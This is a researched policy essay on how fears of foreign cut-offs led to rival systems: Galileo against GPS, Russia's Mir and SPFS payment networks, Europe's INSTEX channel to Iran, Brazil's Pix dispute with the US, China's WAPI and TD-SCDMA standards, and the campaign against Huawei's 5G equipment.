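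A few days later, the transport ministers failed to agree. Britain, Germany, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden opposed the funding, according to The Independent. EU leaders met at Laeken in Belgium the following week and put off the decision until March. Since the main opponents had objected to the cost before Wolfowitz wrote, his letter probably contributed little to the delay.

American pressure against Galileo became more useful to the project's supporters once the press reported it. Loyola de Palacio, the European transport commissioner, complained of it publicly. The Commission's transport department, in a note published by Times Higher Education as *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), accused Washington of protecting a monopoly and warned that without Galileo Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years. France's president,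 Jacques Chirac, spoke of Europe becoming an American vassal. Times Higher Education's *'No need' for Galileo, says US* (2002) reported that the US State Department said on 7 March 2002 that it saw "no compelling need for Galileo". The Commission replied that Europeans would decide for themselves whether they needed it.

On 26 March the transport ministers released €450 million to develop Galileo. Germany, the largest of the doubters, had dropped its objections by the end of February, so the letter could have influenced its decision, but the State Department's statement came too late. The terms of the deal suggest that ministers had more ordinary concerns than American pressure. DW's *Sharing Space* (2002) reports that they agreed to share the costs with private companies. According to Agence Europe's *Galileo agreement release of EUR 450 million funding package*, Britain, the Netherlands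 and Denmark accepted a compromise that kept companies out of the joint venture until the end of 2003, to prevent conflicts of interest. Ministers also had a deadline, because €550 million of matching money from ESA was due to lapse at the end of March.

Lewis, relying on press reports, thinks the letter may have backfired, as American appeals to European defence ministries often did. Lewis also doubts that a gentler approach, with more foreign involvement in running GPS, would have stopped Galileo. *GPS versus Galileo* (Beidleman 2006), a study by a US Air Force officer, likewise attributes the project to a mixture of better performance, independence and economic gain. American pressure probably made it more embarrassing to vote no, but the wish for independence was years older, and the votes that had been missing in December seem to have depended on money. Europe also remained divided after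 the quarrel. In December 2002, according to ESA's *Galileo* (2002), Germany and Spain rejected a compromise on ESA's part in the project that thirteen other member states were ready to accept.

### How the two sides came to share a frequency

Washington gradually gave up opposing Galileo. According to Lewis, it first argued that a modernised GPS would make Galileo unnecessary, then that Galileo should be a subordinate part of GPS. In 2003 it recognised that it could not stop a determined Europe and began to focus on making the two systems compatible.

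Engineers had to settle how much interference each side would tolerate. Hein describes the talks in a second column, Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*. The two delegations agreed that neither system should weaken reception of the other by more than 0.1 decibels, or about 2%, for the worst-placed user. American analysts calculated that one component of Galileo's planned signal could weaken military reception by more than 0.5 decibels, or about 11%. For a time the delegations disagreed about the size of the problem because they were using different mathematical conventions.

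Europe eventually removed that component from its open signal. In return, the US adopted the simpler European signal design for its future civilian signal. The agreement the two sides signed in June 2004 also covered trade, after the US had worried that Europe might withhold technical details from American manufacturers or force airlines to use Galileo.

In Lewis's account of the frequency deal, the US accepted an independent Galileo and Europe accepted American terms on security and trade. This is fairer than The Space Review's description of the deal as an almost total American victory. That description fits the M-code, but Washington had set out to keep GPS as the single world standard and failed.

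The agreement allowed for later improvements, and in 2006 both sides adopted a signal that reduced one source of positioning error by 40%. They specified how the signal's power should be spread across frequencies but let each operator generate it with its own technology. Chinese engineers later designed a third way to match this pattern for BeiDou, China's system, partly to avoid patents that two British engineers had filed. Both sides could also measure compliance, which would be harder under shared technical rules for AI.

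### What Galileo cost and when it arrived

In 2000 the Commission expected to build Galileo for €3.25 billion, with up to €1.5 billion of private money, and to start full services in 2008. The private money never came. *Pulling the plug on Galileo* (Beard, 2007) reported that the eight companies supposed to provide about half the funds could not agree among themselves, and that the plan collapsed in 2007. Companies had good reason to hesitate, since they would have been competing with a free service.

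Beard put the cost at $9.5 billion, or about €7 billion at the time. The figure shows how much taxpayers might have to cover. It is not evidence that construction costs had tripled, because it was close to the Commission's earlier estimate for building the system and running it until 2020. The EU took over all the funding in 2008.

Galileo began its first services in December 2016, eight years late, and did not have enough satellites for its full design until 2024. By October 2026 Europe had launched 34 of its 38 first-generation satellites and ordered 16 of the next generation, the first of which should launch in 2028, according to ESA (2026). ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026) reports that more than five billion smartphone users now receive the signal. Almost all of them probably use GPS as well.

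### Whether cut-offs explain the other systems

China approved its BeiDou satellite navigation programme in 1994, two years before the crisis that is sometimes said to have prompted it, and a Chinese engineer had proposed a satellite positioning system in 1983. China and India both have a story in which they built their own systems because the US switched off GPS during a crisis. In China's story, the crisis came in March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. A retired Chinese officer later claimed that two of them went astray because the US had interfered with GPS, and that this humiliation led to BeiDou. The crisis cannot have started the programme, though it may have brought it more money or urgency.

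During the Kargil war of 1999, Indian troops fought to drive Pakistani forces from mountain positions in Kashmir. In the usual account, India asked for GPS data and the US refused. The US may well have refused access to the encrypted military signal, but it is much less likely to have cut off the civilian one. The US government states that Selective Availability worked only on the whole world at once, and American officials said in 2000 that the final test of denying the signal to a single region had taken place that February, months after the war. The same dates count against the Chinese story, although ordinary jamming was possible in both cases.

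India approved its own regional system, now called NavIC, only in 2006, seven years after Kargil. It was also discussing a role in Galileo around that time, so it seems to have been comparing ways to reduce its dependence more than reacting to a single refusal. NavIC covers India and its surroundings, but by mid-2025 only four of the eleven satellites launched for it were still providing positioning data.

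China also tried joining Europe's Galileo project. It signed an agreement in 2003, contributed money and took part in technical groups, but became less involved as BeiDou matured. Lewis had warned in 2004 that China tended to use foreign partnerships to speed up its own space programme. BeiDou has offered a global service since 2020.

Russia's GLONASS has a different origin. The Soviet Union began launching it in 1982 as its own military system, because it would not rely on the Pentagon during the Cold War. GLONASS mainly shows the importance of upkeep, since a country that had chosen it as protection against the US would have had very little for about a decade. Nardon counted only five or six working satellites in 2002, too few for most purposes, and Russia did not restore the full set of 24 until 2011.

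Japan chose to complement GPS. Its QZSS satellites spend much of their time high over Japan, where tall buildings and mountains are less likely to block their signals. According to Lewis, the design was fully compatible with GPS and offered no military service, under principles the two governments had set out in 1998. The US had little to object to, and it had no dispute with Japan like the one with Europe. Even so, Japan is now expanding QZSS to seven satellites, enough to provide a position without GPS. An ally can start by improving the leading power's system and end up with a partial substitute for it.

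The US could degrade or deny the signal, and these governments expected to depend on it more each year. That was reason enough to build their own systems, even without an actual cut-off.

### Why the duplication did so little harm

In Clayton and colleagues' model, a bank that moves its business to a home system makes the shared system less useful to everyone else. But a phone that starts using Galileo doesn't make GPS less useful to others, because the satellites only broadcast and can serve any number of receivers.

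Phones also benefit from combining two systems. The receiver has to solve for one more unknown, the difference between the systems' clocks. But if it receives signals from four satellites in each system, it has eight measurements for five unknowns, and it can keep working when a building blocks some of the satellites. Studies during the negotiations estimated that using two systems would improve accuracy by 25% to 40% in places with poor reception, such as city streets, according to Inside GNSS. More satellites on the same frequency raise the background noise, but the interference limits keep the increase small.

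Combining the systems is easy and inexpensive for users because the operators publish the specifications of their open signals and place several of the signals on the same frequency. One antenna and one cheap chip can receive them all, and the receiver calculates its position from the combined signals. Users don't have to retrain staff or move any data, and most don't know which satellites they are using. All smartphones sold in the EU now have to support Galileo, but the requirement is mild because they can support GPS too.

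The US and the EU also had strong reasons to agree on signals. Careless use of the same spectrum could have damaged both GPS and Galileo, and international rules gave neither side exclusive rights to the frequencies. GPS was free, so the US had no subscription income to lose, and American manufacturers could sell receivers for both systems.

Governments paid for several satellite networks, although Lewis notes that a single jointly run one would have been cheaper and could have performed better. But the cost of a separate network was modest for a large economy. The Commission compared Galileo's development cost to that of about 100 kilometres of high-speed railway, and the cost does not grow with the number of users. Galileo may also have improved GPS. An American colleague told Hein that it was the best investment anyone had made in GPS, because the US began upgrading GPS again after a period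 of stagnation.

Having several systems protects users when any one of them fails. In July 2019 a fault on the ground stopped Galileo's navigation service for about a week, but phones kept working with the other constellations. Users also have much less to fear from a political decision in Washington, because the United States has lost some of its power to deny navigation to others. They are less well protected against jamming, because the main open signals of GPS, Galileo and BeiDou share a frequency and a single jammer can block all three nearby.

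## How cut-offs produced rival payment networks

Countries that feared losing access to American and European payment networks had a harder task than the builders of Galileo and BeiDou, especially for payments that cross a border. A phone can start using a new satellite system without anyone else's agreement, but a payment needs a bank or a shop at the other end that uses the same network.

### Who can stop a payment

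Suppose a hospital in Velmark buys a scanner priced in dollars from a Vietnamese company. The hospital's bank keeps its dollars in an account at a large New York bank, called its correspondent bank. It sends the correspondent bank a message with instructions to pay, but the message itself doesn't move any money. The correspondent bank then takes the money out of the account and passes it to whichever bank holds dollars for the Vietnamese company's bank. This transfer between accounts is called settlement, and the supplier isn't paid until it happens.

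Most of these messages travel over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that belongs to its member banks and other financial firms. More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries used it in 2020 (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023, *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*). SWIFT holds no money, so a bank that loses access to it still has its New York account but struggles to give instructions. If the bank loses that account too, it has trouble paying in dollars, however it sends its messages.

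SWIFT has to obey Belgian and EU law, so the EU can order it to disconnect a bank. The United States has authority over the banks in New York and can threaten SWIFT with sanctions, which it did twice over Iran. In early 2012 American legislation threatened anyone who provided messaging to certain Iranian banks, and in March the EU ordered SWIFT to cut many of them off. The banks returned in 2016 under an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. When the United States left the agreement in 2018, it gave SWIFT six months to disconnect them again. SWIFT complied, although the EU was still in the agreement and no European law required the disconnection.

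Card schemes are easier to control. Visa and Mastercard set the rules for their cards and pass payment requests from the shop's bank to the customer's. Both companies are American, so they must follow American sanctions. They can also choose to leave a country.

SWIFT itself began partly as a defence against an American network. In 1973 a subsidiary of Citibank developed a messaging system, and European banks feared an American monopoly over financial information. That year 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT. Citibank later told its correspondent banks to adopt the system by 31 March 1975, and Cipriani and colleagues report that many resisted.

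### How Russia took over its own card payments

In March 2014 the US imposed sanctions on 20 Russians over the annexation of Crimea. Two of them owned SMP Bank. Within hours, and without notice, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving its customers, according to Finextra's *Visa and MasterCard cut off Russia's sanctions-hit SMP Bank*. They also cut off Bank Rossiya and its subsidiary Sobinbank. Electronic Payments International reported that some Sobinbank customers were abroad when their cards stopped working. Visa soon reconnected SMP Bank, but suspended it again in April after the US put the bank itself on the sanctions list.

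Only a few banks lost service, but the two companies handled about 90% of transactions in Russia, according to The Moscow Times (2014). Applying the same order to every Russian bank would have stopped most card payments in the country.

The cabinet decided in April to create a national payment system under the central bank. It planned to build the system in six months with technology from two existing Russian networks, according to Hobson's *Central Bank to Create National Payment System From Scratch* (2014). Parliament also voted to require foreign card companies to deposit the value of two days of their Russian transactions with the central bank as security. Hobson's *Visa, MasterCard Required to Pay $3.8Bln Security Deposit to Work in Russia* (2014) puts the deposit at $3.8 billion. A deposit that large might have driven Visa and Mastercard out before Russia had anything to replace them.

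The government settled on a more useful arrangement, in which a foreign card company could avoid the deposit by moving its processing of payments inside Russia to NSPK, the new state-owned company. The Moscow Times (2015) reported that Mastercard agreed on 30 December 2014 and that all companies had until the end of March 2015. When someone in Moscow paid a local shop with a Mastercard, NSPK now carried the request between the customer's Russian bank and the shop's. This took the American companies out of Russia's domestic card payments. Nobody needed a new card, and Mastercards still worked abroad through the company's own network.

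Russia's own card, Mir, took longer. NSPK announced the first cards in December 2015, and adoption was slow. According to DL News, it picked up in 2017, after the government required public employers to pay wages through Mir cards. Banks also had to provide them to pensioners and people on welfare. Even with these requirements, Mir had only 25.7% of the market at the end of 2021, according to Interfax (2026).

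### What still worked after 2022

Visa and Mastercard announced their withdrawal from Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their Russian cards kept working in Russian shops and cash machines because NSPK processed those payments. The cards stopped working abroad and in foreign online shops, as the Bank of Russia told customers in *Visa and MasterCard payment cards continue to operate as normal in Russia*. The 2015 rerouting probably protected more domestic payments than Mir did, since most people still used the foreign brands.

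By June 2026 Mir's share had reached 75%, according to www1.ru (2026), a Russian news site. This is a poor measure of whether customers prefer it, because its main competitors had stopped issuing cards. Visa and Mastercard cards still had almost 17% of the market four years after the companies left. Some banks don't expect to finish replacing them until 2030. To speed this up, NSPK will cut the fee that one bank pays another on payments made with these cards to 1% in 2027 and to zero in 2028.

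Russia had also prepared for losing access to SWIFT. In September 2014 the European Parliament called for Russia's exclusion in a non-binding resolution. SWIFT objected and kept serving Russian banks, but the Russian central bank still began building its own messaging network, SPFS, that year. SWIFT's message formats are public, so SPFS could use them and banks did not have to learn a new standard. In 2021 SPFS carried about 20% of transfers within Russia.

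In March 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks. Three more followed in June. SPFS could carry their messages to other Russian banks, but a foreign bank had to join before it could receive them. Even then, an SPFS message could not make a New York bank release dollars to a customer under sanctions.

### How Washington limited Mir and SPFS abroad

In its 2022 notice, the Bank of Russia advised travellers to take cash, or Mir cards for the few places that accepted them. It listed Turkey, Vietnam, Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, along with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia.

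In September 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the head of NSPK. It also warned that foreign banks signing new or wider agreements with the company risked helping Russia evade sanctions, as *Russia vows to continue Mir card expansion after new US sanctions* reported. The Bank of Russia replied that its foreign partners decided for themselves whether to accept Mir, according to Interfax (2022). They did, but this was a problem for Russia because a Kazakh bank that accepted Mir could earn some fees from Russian visitors but risked losing its access to dollars. Clayton and colleagues estimate that finance accounts for much of the American coalition's power over other countries, so most banks would have found the choice easy.

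The Treasury sanctioned NSPK itself in February 2024, which increased the risk for every foreign bank in the system. According to www1.ru (2025), by late 2025 Mir worked normally abroad only in Belarus, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, and to a limited extent in Cuba, Armenia, Vietnam and Tajikistan. Turkey, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan were no longer on the site's list. It gives no reason, but the change fits the American warnings.

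SPFS met the same obstacle. Over 150 foreign banks in 20 countries used it in 2024, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Warns Foreign Financial Institutions Against Joining Russian Financial Messaging Center*. In November of that year, the US Treasury warned that banks joining it risked sanctions. A foreign bank has little reason to take that risk, because it can already reach most of the world through SWIFT. SPFS is useful to it mainly for dealing with the Russian banks that SWIFT has disconnected, and those are the dealings the US government most wants to stop.

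### Why Europe's channel to Iran carried one payment

France, Germany and Britain tried to protect their trade with Iran from the American sanctions of 2018. In January 2019 they created INSTEX, a company that matched payments so that no money had to move between Europe and Iran. Suppose a German firm sells €100,000 of medicine to an Iranian hospital, while an Italian firm buys €100,000 of pistachios from an Iranian grower. The Italian firm pays the German one, the hospital pays the grower, and neither payment needs SWIFT or a bank in New York.

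The method only works well if trade flows in both directions. In May 2019 the US cancelled the waivers that had let some countries buy Iranian oil, and European purchases ended, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. That removed the largest payments INSTEX could have set against European exports.

INSTEX completed only one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of medicine for blood conditions in March 2020. More European governments had bought shares by then, and in March 2023 the ten shareholder countries decided to close it. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023), the founders blamed Iran for refusing all the other deals and described strong demand from European exporters, mainly of humanitarian goods. According to the Financial Tribune, Iran's foreign ministry replied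 that Europe was covering up its failure to become financially independent of the US.

Iranian refusals may well explain why the humanitarian sales stalled, but not why INSTEX attracted so little other business. GTR's *Europe-Iran trade vehicle completes first transaction* mentions long-standing doubts about whether INSTEX could survive American hostility. The most likely reason is that firms risked sanctions for trading with Iran, however they were paid. A manufacturer with customers in Iran and the United States could lose the American ones even if it never touched a dollar. INSTEX gave such a firm a new way to be paid but did nothing to make up for the American business it could lose, so staying out of Iran was still the sensible choice.

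### Payment systems with other motives

Several countries built payment systems that also reduce their dependence on American firms, although no one had cut them off. China is the most ambiguous case. Its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) opened in 2015, and IESE Insight traces it to Iran's exclusion from SWIFT in 2012. Cipriani and colleagues say it had a broader purpose of encouraging the use of China's currency, the renminbi, in trade and finance. The design supports their reading, because CIPS settles payments in renminbi as well as carrying messages, and large American banks take part directly.

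CIPS had 1,280 participants from 103 countries in January 2022 and handled about 80 trillion yuan ($12.7 trillion) in 2021. That was about 0.3% of the payment volume on SWIFT. Most CIPS transactions also used SWIFT for their messages, because many firms had no separate CIPS terminal. These figures are almost five years old, and CIPS has probably grown since. But it remains useful only to people willing to be paid in renminbi. At the end of 2020, the renminbi made up 2% of the trade finance on SWIFT, and the dollar made up 86%.

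Fear of a cut-off explains less in India. The country has run its own network for messages between domestic banks since 2001, over a decade before SWIFT disconnected Iran. Its Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts within seconds, and its national card scheme, RuPay, help Indians pay each other at low cost. According to the Atlantic Council, the US government objected in a 2026 trade report to Indian rules on UPI and RuPay that seem to favour local industry over foreign suppliers.

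The US had made a similar complaint against China in 2010, when it took a case to the World Trade Organization over rules that steered renminbi card payments to the Chinese company UnionPay. It won part of the case in 2012, but foreign card companies still waited years for licences.

Europe depends heavily on American card companies. International schemes handled about 61% of card payments in the euro area in 2022, and thirteen euro countries had no other card schemes. The European Central Bank began to speak of "payments sovereignty" around 2019, soon after SWIFT went along with American sanctions on Iran. But Europe also had an older problem, since each country had its own retail payment systems and few of them worked across borders. Wero, a service that a group of European banks launched in 2024, avoids the card schemes by moving money directly between bank accounts. The digital euro would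 be central bank money in electronic form. It was in its pilot phase in June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, so it does not yet offer any protection. As with Galileo, Europeans are preparing for a cut-off that they have not experienced themselves.

### The American case against Pix

Brazil's central bank launched Pix in 2020. People and businesses use it to send money in seconds, and its volume reached $6.7 trillion in 2025. The Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) lists Pix's aims as efficiency, security, innovation, open access and bringing more people into the financial system. These aims are enough to explain why Brazil built Pix, since American pressure came only after it had succeeded.

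In July 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into Brazilian trade practices, including electronic payments. It concluded in June 2026 that Brazil had treated American payment companies unfairly. Its main objection was that Brazil's central bank regulates the payments market while running one of the competitors, Pix. The bank requires large financial institutions to offer Pix and display it prominently in their apps. It also makes Pix free for individuals and caps fees for businesses.

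Brazil replied that Pix is open to foreign firms on equal terms. Google had been the largest company starting Pix payments on customers' behalf, and Visa had permission to do the same. Brazil added that the US Federal Reserve both regulates banks and runs an instant payment system, FedNow. Brazil's argument is strong on whether American firms can use Pix but weaker on whether they can compete with it, because no private company can force its product into the banking apps its rivals' customers use.

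The US imposed a 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods in July 2026. On 25 November it proposed a further 10% on aircraft and a new duty on sugar to "help bring Brazil to the table", as the trade representative put it (Xinhua, *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports*, 2026). The public can comment until 30 December. *Brasil critica possível novo tarifaço dos Estados Unidos* (Brandão, 2026) reports that Brazil's government accused Washington of trying to interfere in Pix and said it would not give in. The tariffs also punish Brazil for its policies on ethanol, deforestation, social media and other matters, so nobody can say how much of the cost is due to Pix.

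The dispute has nevertheless changed what Pix means politically. Many Brazilians now see it as a symbol of digital sovereignty, according to CITP's *Fintech regulation and digital sovereignty*. The Rio Times (2026) reports that Colombia's president used the American criticism to call for Pix across Latin America. A Brazilian government that weakened Pix now would seem to be surrendering to a foreign power, even if it had good technical reasons.

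### Why the home network is the easier one to replace

Payment networks have strong network effects, but for most everyday purchases those effects stop at the border. Someone buying bread in Moscow needs a card that works in Moscow. The Russian government had authority over the baker's bank, the customer's bank and, for millions of people, the employer or pension fund that paid the customer. It could require all of them by law to use NSPK. Much of what the country needed was also already in place, since the government reused existing cards and public message formats.

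Mir and SPFS come close to the purely domestic alternative in Clayton and colleagues' model. Russia could create a large domestic network by decree, but it had no authority over the foreign banks that would have made the network useful abroad. It could only offer them some Russian business, while the US could threaten their access to dollars. Judging by INSTEX, wealthy governments friendly to the US face much the same difficulty when the firms they want to help also need the US market.

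A country may find it easier to connect its domestic payment system to others than to persuade foreign banks to join it. More than 100 countries now run instant payment systems, and the Atlantic Council reports growing efforts to link them so that people can pay across borders in local currencies. If Velmark linked its system to a neighbour's, shops in both countries would gain customers without joining anything new. But the banks would still have to settle what they owed each other. If Velmark sold its neighbour much more than it bought, its banks would build up more of the neighbour's currency than they could use, and would probably ask for dollars instead.

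## How royalties, bans and shared standards shaped rival telecoms systems

A phone from Hanoi works in Madrid because its maker and both countries' networks follow the same mobile standard. Nobody can switch off a published standard the way the United States can cut a bank off from dollars, but companies that own patents on the technology can charge royalties to everyone who uses it. China tried twice to replace a foreign standard with its own and failed both times, then did much better by working within shared standards.

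### How a standard gives power without a cut-off

A mobile standard is a set of documents that specifies how phones and base stations exchange signals. 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies, has written most mobile standards since the late 1990s. Its member companies send engineers to committees, where they propose solutions to technical problems and argue until they reach a consensus. Formal votes are rare. A company that can afford to send many engineers and develop many proposals has more influence, and it usually applies for a patent on a solution before proposing it.

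A standard-essential patent covers an invention that any product following the standard must use. Its owner could in principle shut competitors out of the market, so standards bodies ask owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The promise does not set a price. If one owner charges 5% of a phone's price, the maker of a $200 phone owes that owner $10 and must also pay other owners.

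Countries may therefore agree that they want one standard and still fight over which. Suppose that Velmark and a neighbour would each gain 4 from separate standards. If both use Velmark's, Velmark gains 10 and the neighbour 6, and if both use the neighbour's, the gains are reversed. Both countries do better with either shared standard than with separate ones, but each prefers its own. Both shared standards lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that disputes over global communications were mostly of this kind. States disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, rather than missing a bargain that would have helped everyone, and their relative power helped decide the outcome.

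A large home market strengthens a country's bargaining position. If the neighbour could earn 7 from its own standard, it would refuse the 6, and Velmark would have to offer better terms. China had by far the largest home market of any country that might plausibly have set its own standard.

### WAPI, the standard that chipmakers refused to build

Early Wi-Fi had weak security. In May 2003 China issued two wireless security standards, together known as WAPI, and made them compulsory from 1 December, according to *WAPI* (Rollins, 2004), a presentation by an American industry lobbyist. A speaker told a conference of ANSI, the American standards institute, that China disclosed the encryption algorithm only to selected domestic manufacturers, including Huawei, ZTE and Legend (now Lenovo). Foreign companies would have had to work with one of about two dozen designated Chinese firms, some of which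 were their competitors. Cromer (2005), in *China's WAPI Policy*, found it unclear whether WAPI was any more secure than Wi-Fi.

Under pressure from Washington, China moved the deadline to 1 June 2004. Then in March, Intel said it would stop selling its wireless products in China on the day the rule took effect, The Register (2004) reported. Broadcom, another American chipmaker, also said it would not develop WAPI equipment, according to eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004).

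On 21 April, after a day of trade talks in Washington, Chinese vice premier Wu Yi suspended the requirement indefinitely. China also promised "technology neutrality" in third-generation (3G) mobile networks, according to InternetNews' *China Backs Down on WAPI Deadline*. In return, eWeek reported, the Bush administration agreed to reconsider its ban on exporting some technology with military uses, and China avoided concessions on a 17% tax on imported chips.

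China demanded exclusivity for WAPI, its own wireless standard, before it could supply the product itself. Wi-Fi chips already worked everywhere, and Chinese factories needed them for the laptops they exported. From 2009 China compromised by approving phones with Wi-Fi as long as they also supported WAPI, and Apple added WAPI to the iPhone the following year. Supporting both cost manufacturers little, as did complying with the European rule that phones must receive Galileo signals.

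### TD-SCDMA, the standard that one company had to use

China's second attempt was a 3G standard called TD-SCDMA. The American company Qualcomm owned important patents on CDMA, the technique behind the main 3G standards. China wanted to pay less in royalties and give its own manufacturers an advantage, and national pride mattered too. State-owned Datang developed the standard with help from Germany's Siemens, and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, approved it.

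Supporters of TD-SCDMA promised low royalties and fast development. One told the South China Morning Post that Chinese engineers had needed only four or five years to develop it, while the foreign standards had taken more than ten (*Beijing has much at stake on 3G plan*). The royalty savings were doubtful from the start. RCR Wireless News reported that Qualcomm planned to charge for TD-SCDMA too, because it considered the underlying technology its own. Datang disputed this and argued that Chinese engineers had developed most of the technology, according to *3G in China*.

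The Chinese government delayed 3G while TD-SCDMA matured and did not issue licences until January 2009, although Japan had had 3G since 2001. China technically kept its 2004 promise by licensing all three main standards, but it gave the two international ones to China Unicom and China Telecom and required China Mobile, the world's largest operator by subscribers, to use TD-SCDMA.

Customers got worse service. *The TD-SCDMA drama* (TechNode, 2011) called TD-SCDMA the worst of the three networks on performance alone. A Stanford researcher quoted by Knowledge at Wharton thought Chinese officials were beginning to realise the consequences of their mistake but would never admit it.

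By the end of 2014 the network had cost more than 188 billion yuan, and spending on promotion and compatible phones brought China Mobile's total to about 200 billion yuan ($32 billion), according to Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014). That total was over three times Beard's estimate for Galileo. By then China Mobile had decided to phase the network out after five years and move its customers to 4G, according to RCR Wireless News' *RIP*. Not all of this spending was wasted, since China Mobile needed some kind of 3G network and could reuse masts and cables.

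In *Balancing Between 'De Facto' and 'De Jure' in Standard-setting Strategy*, Yan and Li classify WAPI as a failure and TD-SCDMA as a success. TD-SCDMA won international approval and reached the market, but it failed to replace the foreign standards. Even in China, two of the three operators used other standards, and no other country built a large network with it.

### How China did better inside the common standards

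The "TD" in TD-SCDMA stands for time division, which means the phone and the base station take turns on one frequency. Most other 3G networks used a separate frequency for each direction. The 4G standard, LTE, included both methods, and Chinese companies put their effort into the time-division version, TD-LTE. The two versions were similar enough for one chip to handle both. China Mobile could now use the method it knew and buy phones and equipment from almost any manufacturer.

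Marukawa (2014) reviewed this history and found that the rewards for winning a standards war had shrunk. Marukawa argues that companies and governments fight hardest over a standard when they expect a large market and switching between standards is costly. Chips that support several standards make switching cheap, so owning a separate standard is worth less.

Chinese companies then played a larger part in writing the 5G standard. In 2016 the 3GPP engineers had to choose a method for correcting transmission errors. Qualcomm supported LDPC codes, and Huawei supported polar codes, which a Turkish professor had invented. The engineers chose LDPC for users' data and polar codes for the control signals that manage the connection. By most counts Huawei has since declared more patents essential to 5G than any other company, although companies make these declarations themselves and many of the patents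 may not be essential. In 2021 Huawei announced that it would charge royalties of at most $2.50 per 5G phone, while Qualcomm's standard terms allow up to $13.

China also lowered its royalty payments. In 2015 its competition regulator fined Qualcomm $975 million, and Qualcomm agreed to calculate Chinese royalties on 65% of a phone's price. At a rate of 5%, the maker of a $200 phone now owed $6.50 instead of $10. A small country could not easily have won this concession, because Qualcomm could have afforded to lose that country's business.

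China's failed attempt to build a rival system therefore ended with China joining a shared standard on better terms. It is hard to know how much TD-SCDMA contributed to this outcome. Engineers who worked on it learned a method that most 5G networks now use, and it may have made the threat of a separate Chinese standard more believable. But Huawei's research budget and the size of the Chinese market would probably have given China influence anyway.

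After the US government restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, American companies were unsure whether their engineers could legally discuss technology with Huawei's at standards meetings, and some held back. The government realized that staying away would leave more of the decisions to Huawei, so in June 2020 it changed the rule to let American companies take part.

### The campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment

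By the late 2010s Huawei was the largest maker of mobile network equipment. It sold good equipment cheaply, with help from the Chinese state. *The "Huawei Saga" in Europe Revisited* (Rühlig, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that put this help at up to $75 billion over 25 years. It also reports that two Chinese state banks lent Huawei's customers about $30 billion.

American officials feared that China could use the equipment to spy or to shut networks down. Investigators have found careless engineering in Huawei's products but no proof of deliberate backdoors. Rühlig thinks the danger is real even without such proof, because operators depend on the supplier for maintenance long after the sale, and Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services.

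The US had no large manufacturer of its own to offer, so when it asked other countries to refuse Huawei, it was asking them to buy mostly from Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland or Samsung of South Korea. Australia announced a ban in August 2018, and the US effectively barred Huawei from its own 5G networks in May 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that countries using Huawei could lose intelligence sharing and military ties. In August 2020 the State Department expanded the campaign into the Clean Network, which asked governments and companies to keep untrusted Chinese suppliers out of mobile networks, undersea cables, cloud services and app stores.

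American pressure had mixed results. The American ambassador in Berlin threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Germany, but Rühlig reports that nothing came of it. Britain responded more to American export controls. In January 2020 it decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In May the US barred manufacturers anywhere from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. Two months later Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027, because it could no longer be confident about the chips Huawei would use instead.

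Deutsche Telekom, about 30% owned by the German government, responded to the same danger in the opposite way. Rühlig describes a confidential contract under which Huawei stored components containing American technology in Europe, so that Telekom could keep using Huawei if Washington cut off Huawei's supplies.

### Which countries refused

Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei?*, classified the policies of 70 of the world's larger economies in October 2021, mainly from news reports.

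| Position on Huawei's 5G equipment | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 6 | Australia, Britain, Japan, Sweden |
| Considerable restrictions, or operators chose other suppliers | 23 | Canada, France, Germany, India, Vietnam |
| Mostly open | 23 | Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Turkey |
| Full use | 18 | Hungary, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

More than half of the countries were open to Huawei after three years of American pressure. Christie and colleagues found that reliance on the US for security best predicted which countries refused. In their model, a country with the smallest American military presence had a 44% chance of using Huawei without restrictions, compared with 5% for one with the largest. Buying American weapons had a similar effect. Trade with the US made no measurable difference, but countries that imported more from China were somewhat more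 likely to accept Huawei.

This suggests that American military protection influenced governments' decisions on Huawei more than the American market did. The study cannot show that protection caused the refusals, because fear of China may lead a government both to welcome American troops and to distrust Huawei. It also tested security ties and trade in separate models, so the effect attributed to one could partly reflect the other.

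The categories also reflect countries' policies better than the equipment in their networks. Germany counts as restrictive, yet Rühlig estimates that about 60% of its radio network is Chinese and expects little change before 2028. The German government had avoided a decision for years, partly because it feared for its car industry after the Chinese ambassador warned of "consequences". In July 2024 the three main operators agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from the core of their networks by the end of 2026 and replace critical management software by the end of 2029. The operators could keep the antennas and base stations, and Rühlig considers the agreement largely symbolic.

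### Where European rules stand in 2026

The EU's member states agreed on common but non-binding recommendations in January 2020. Sweden banned Chinese suppliers, while Hungary stayed open to them. France issued licences for only three to eight years, which made buying from Huawei risky. By August 2024 only eleven of the 27 members had used their legal powers against high-risk suppliers, according to Euronews' *Eleven EU countries took 5G security measures to ban Huawei, ZTE* (2024).

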